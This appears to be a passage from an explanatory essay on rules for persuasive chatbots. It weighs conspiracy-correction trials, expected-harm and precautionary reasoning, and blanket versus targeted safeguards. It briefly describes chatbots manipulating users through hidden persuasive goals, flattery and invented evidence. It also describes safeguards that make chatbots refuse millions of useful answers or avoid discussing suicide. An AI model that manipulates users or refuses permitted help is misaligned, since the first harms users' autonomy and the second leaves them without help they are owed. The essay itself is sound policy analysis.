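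The effect held up when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the conversation as a debate, and when the AI's replies were half as long. It also held up when participants read a single tailored message instead of having a conversation. The effect even held up when the researchers instructed the AI to inform people and not to persuade them, which is the most useful finding for anyone writing rules. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

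So a chatbot could probably correct conspiracy beliefs about as well without hidden goals, flattery or emotional pressure. It could not do so if its makers told it to avoid contradicting users on sensitive subjects. These results suggest that rules against manipulative methods would interfere less with such corrections than rules against changing people's minds.

The benefits should be discounted for the same reasons as the harms. If we dismiss the large effects of persuasive chatbots on voters for lack of exposure, we should not count the full 0.45 SD as a benefit. The conspiracy-theory trials were survey experiments, and someone devoted to a conspiracy theory may never ask a chatbot to refute it. The participants were also ordinary survey takers, so the trials do not show that evidence would help someone with a psychotic delusion.

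### Expected harm or precaution?

Even if everyone agreed on the evidence, they could disagree about what to do. One approach is to estimate the expected harm of each option, by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how bad it would be and adding up the results. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 200 severe cases a year but make the chatbot refuse five million useful answers. If one severe case is as bad as 10,000 lost answers, the safeguard does more harm than good:

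200 × 10,000 = 2 million, which is less than 5 million

If one severe case is as bad as 50,000 lost answers, the benefit is equivalent to avoiding 10 million lost answers, and the safeguard is clearly worthwhile. If there is only a 40% chance that the chatbot causes these cases, the expected benefit falls to 4 million, and the safeguard is no longer worthwhile. No experiment can determine how many lost answers are as bad as one death, but this method at least requires people to state the number they are using.

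Advocates of precaution think that society should act against serious or irreversible harm before anyone has proved it. They can point out that lost answers are a nuisance spread over millions of people, while a suicide is permanent. They also object to treating all uncertainty alike. A certainty of 1,000 cases and a one-in-ten chance of 10,000 have the same expected harm, but the second could be a disaster, and avoiding it may justify accepting greater sacrifices.

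The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that precaution often gives no guidance because every option carries some serious risk. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide may leave without help someone who would have talked to nobody else. RotaShield raised the same difficulty. Withdrawing the vaccine was fairly easy to justify in the United States, where rotavirus killed only a few dozen children a year, but harder to justify worldwide, where it killed hundreds of thousands.

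Suppose one child in 300 in a poor country would die of rotavirus, and the vaccine would halve that risk. Vaccinating a million infants would then prevent about 1,700 deaths and cause about 100 bowel blockages. A decision that was cautious in one place was therefore arguably reckless in the other, even though the side effect was equally real in both.

Current rules combine the expected-harm and precautionary approaches. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm. The EU's bans are more precautionary because they apply once significant harm is reasonably likely, even if none has occurred. But the Commission also considers how many people a practice affects and whether the harm is reversible.

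Precaution seems most reasonable where a safeguard is easy to introduce and easy to undo. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering can change it back if users turn out to be worse off. Where a safeguard would itself put people at risk or remove something valuable, somebody has to weigh that loss against the harm it would prevent, even if the estimates are rough.

### General limits, targeted safeguards or waiting

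Limits that apply to everyone have the advantage that nobody has to identify the vulnerable users. A company could forbid hidden persuasive goals, invented evidence and excessive flattery in all conversations. The conspiracy trials suggest that little of value would be lost. Such limits could also prevent many cases that a screen would miss, based on Rose's argument about small risks in large populations. They would reduce covert political influence too, which targeted safeguards would not. But the limits might do little for a user who responds unusually.

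Safeguards for high-risk conversations would focus on those where severe harm seems most likely, without having to label anyone as ill. A chatbot could become more careful when a conversation has run for hundreds of messages and the user describes being persecuted, or when someone mentions suicide. The results on long conversations in DelusionEval support this, and a false alarm would do little more than give the user a cautious reply. People could still get round the safeguards by starting a new conversation, and nobody has yet shown that they reduce hospital admissions or deaths.

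There is also a serious argument for waiting. The number of severe cases that chatbots cause could be close to zero or in the tens of thousands, and a measure that sounds protective can backfire. If companies or lawmakers act on vivid news stories, they may adopt ineffective safeguards that are hard to remove because nobody wants to be blamed for the next death. This argument is strongest against drastic measures, such as suspending accounts or banning whole subjects.

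Waiting is useful only if someone gathers the missing evidence in the meantime. Health officials could investigate RotaShield within months because clinics had recorded who received it and when. Waiting would produce evidence about chatbots only if hospitals started asking patients about their chatbot use and companies shared dated usage records with patients' consent. Researchers would also do better to study behaviours that recur across products, such as flattery in long conversations, because a company may retire a particular model before they finish studying it.
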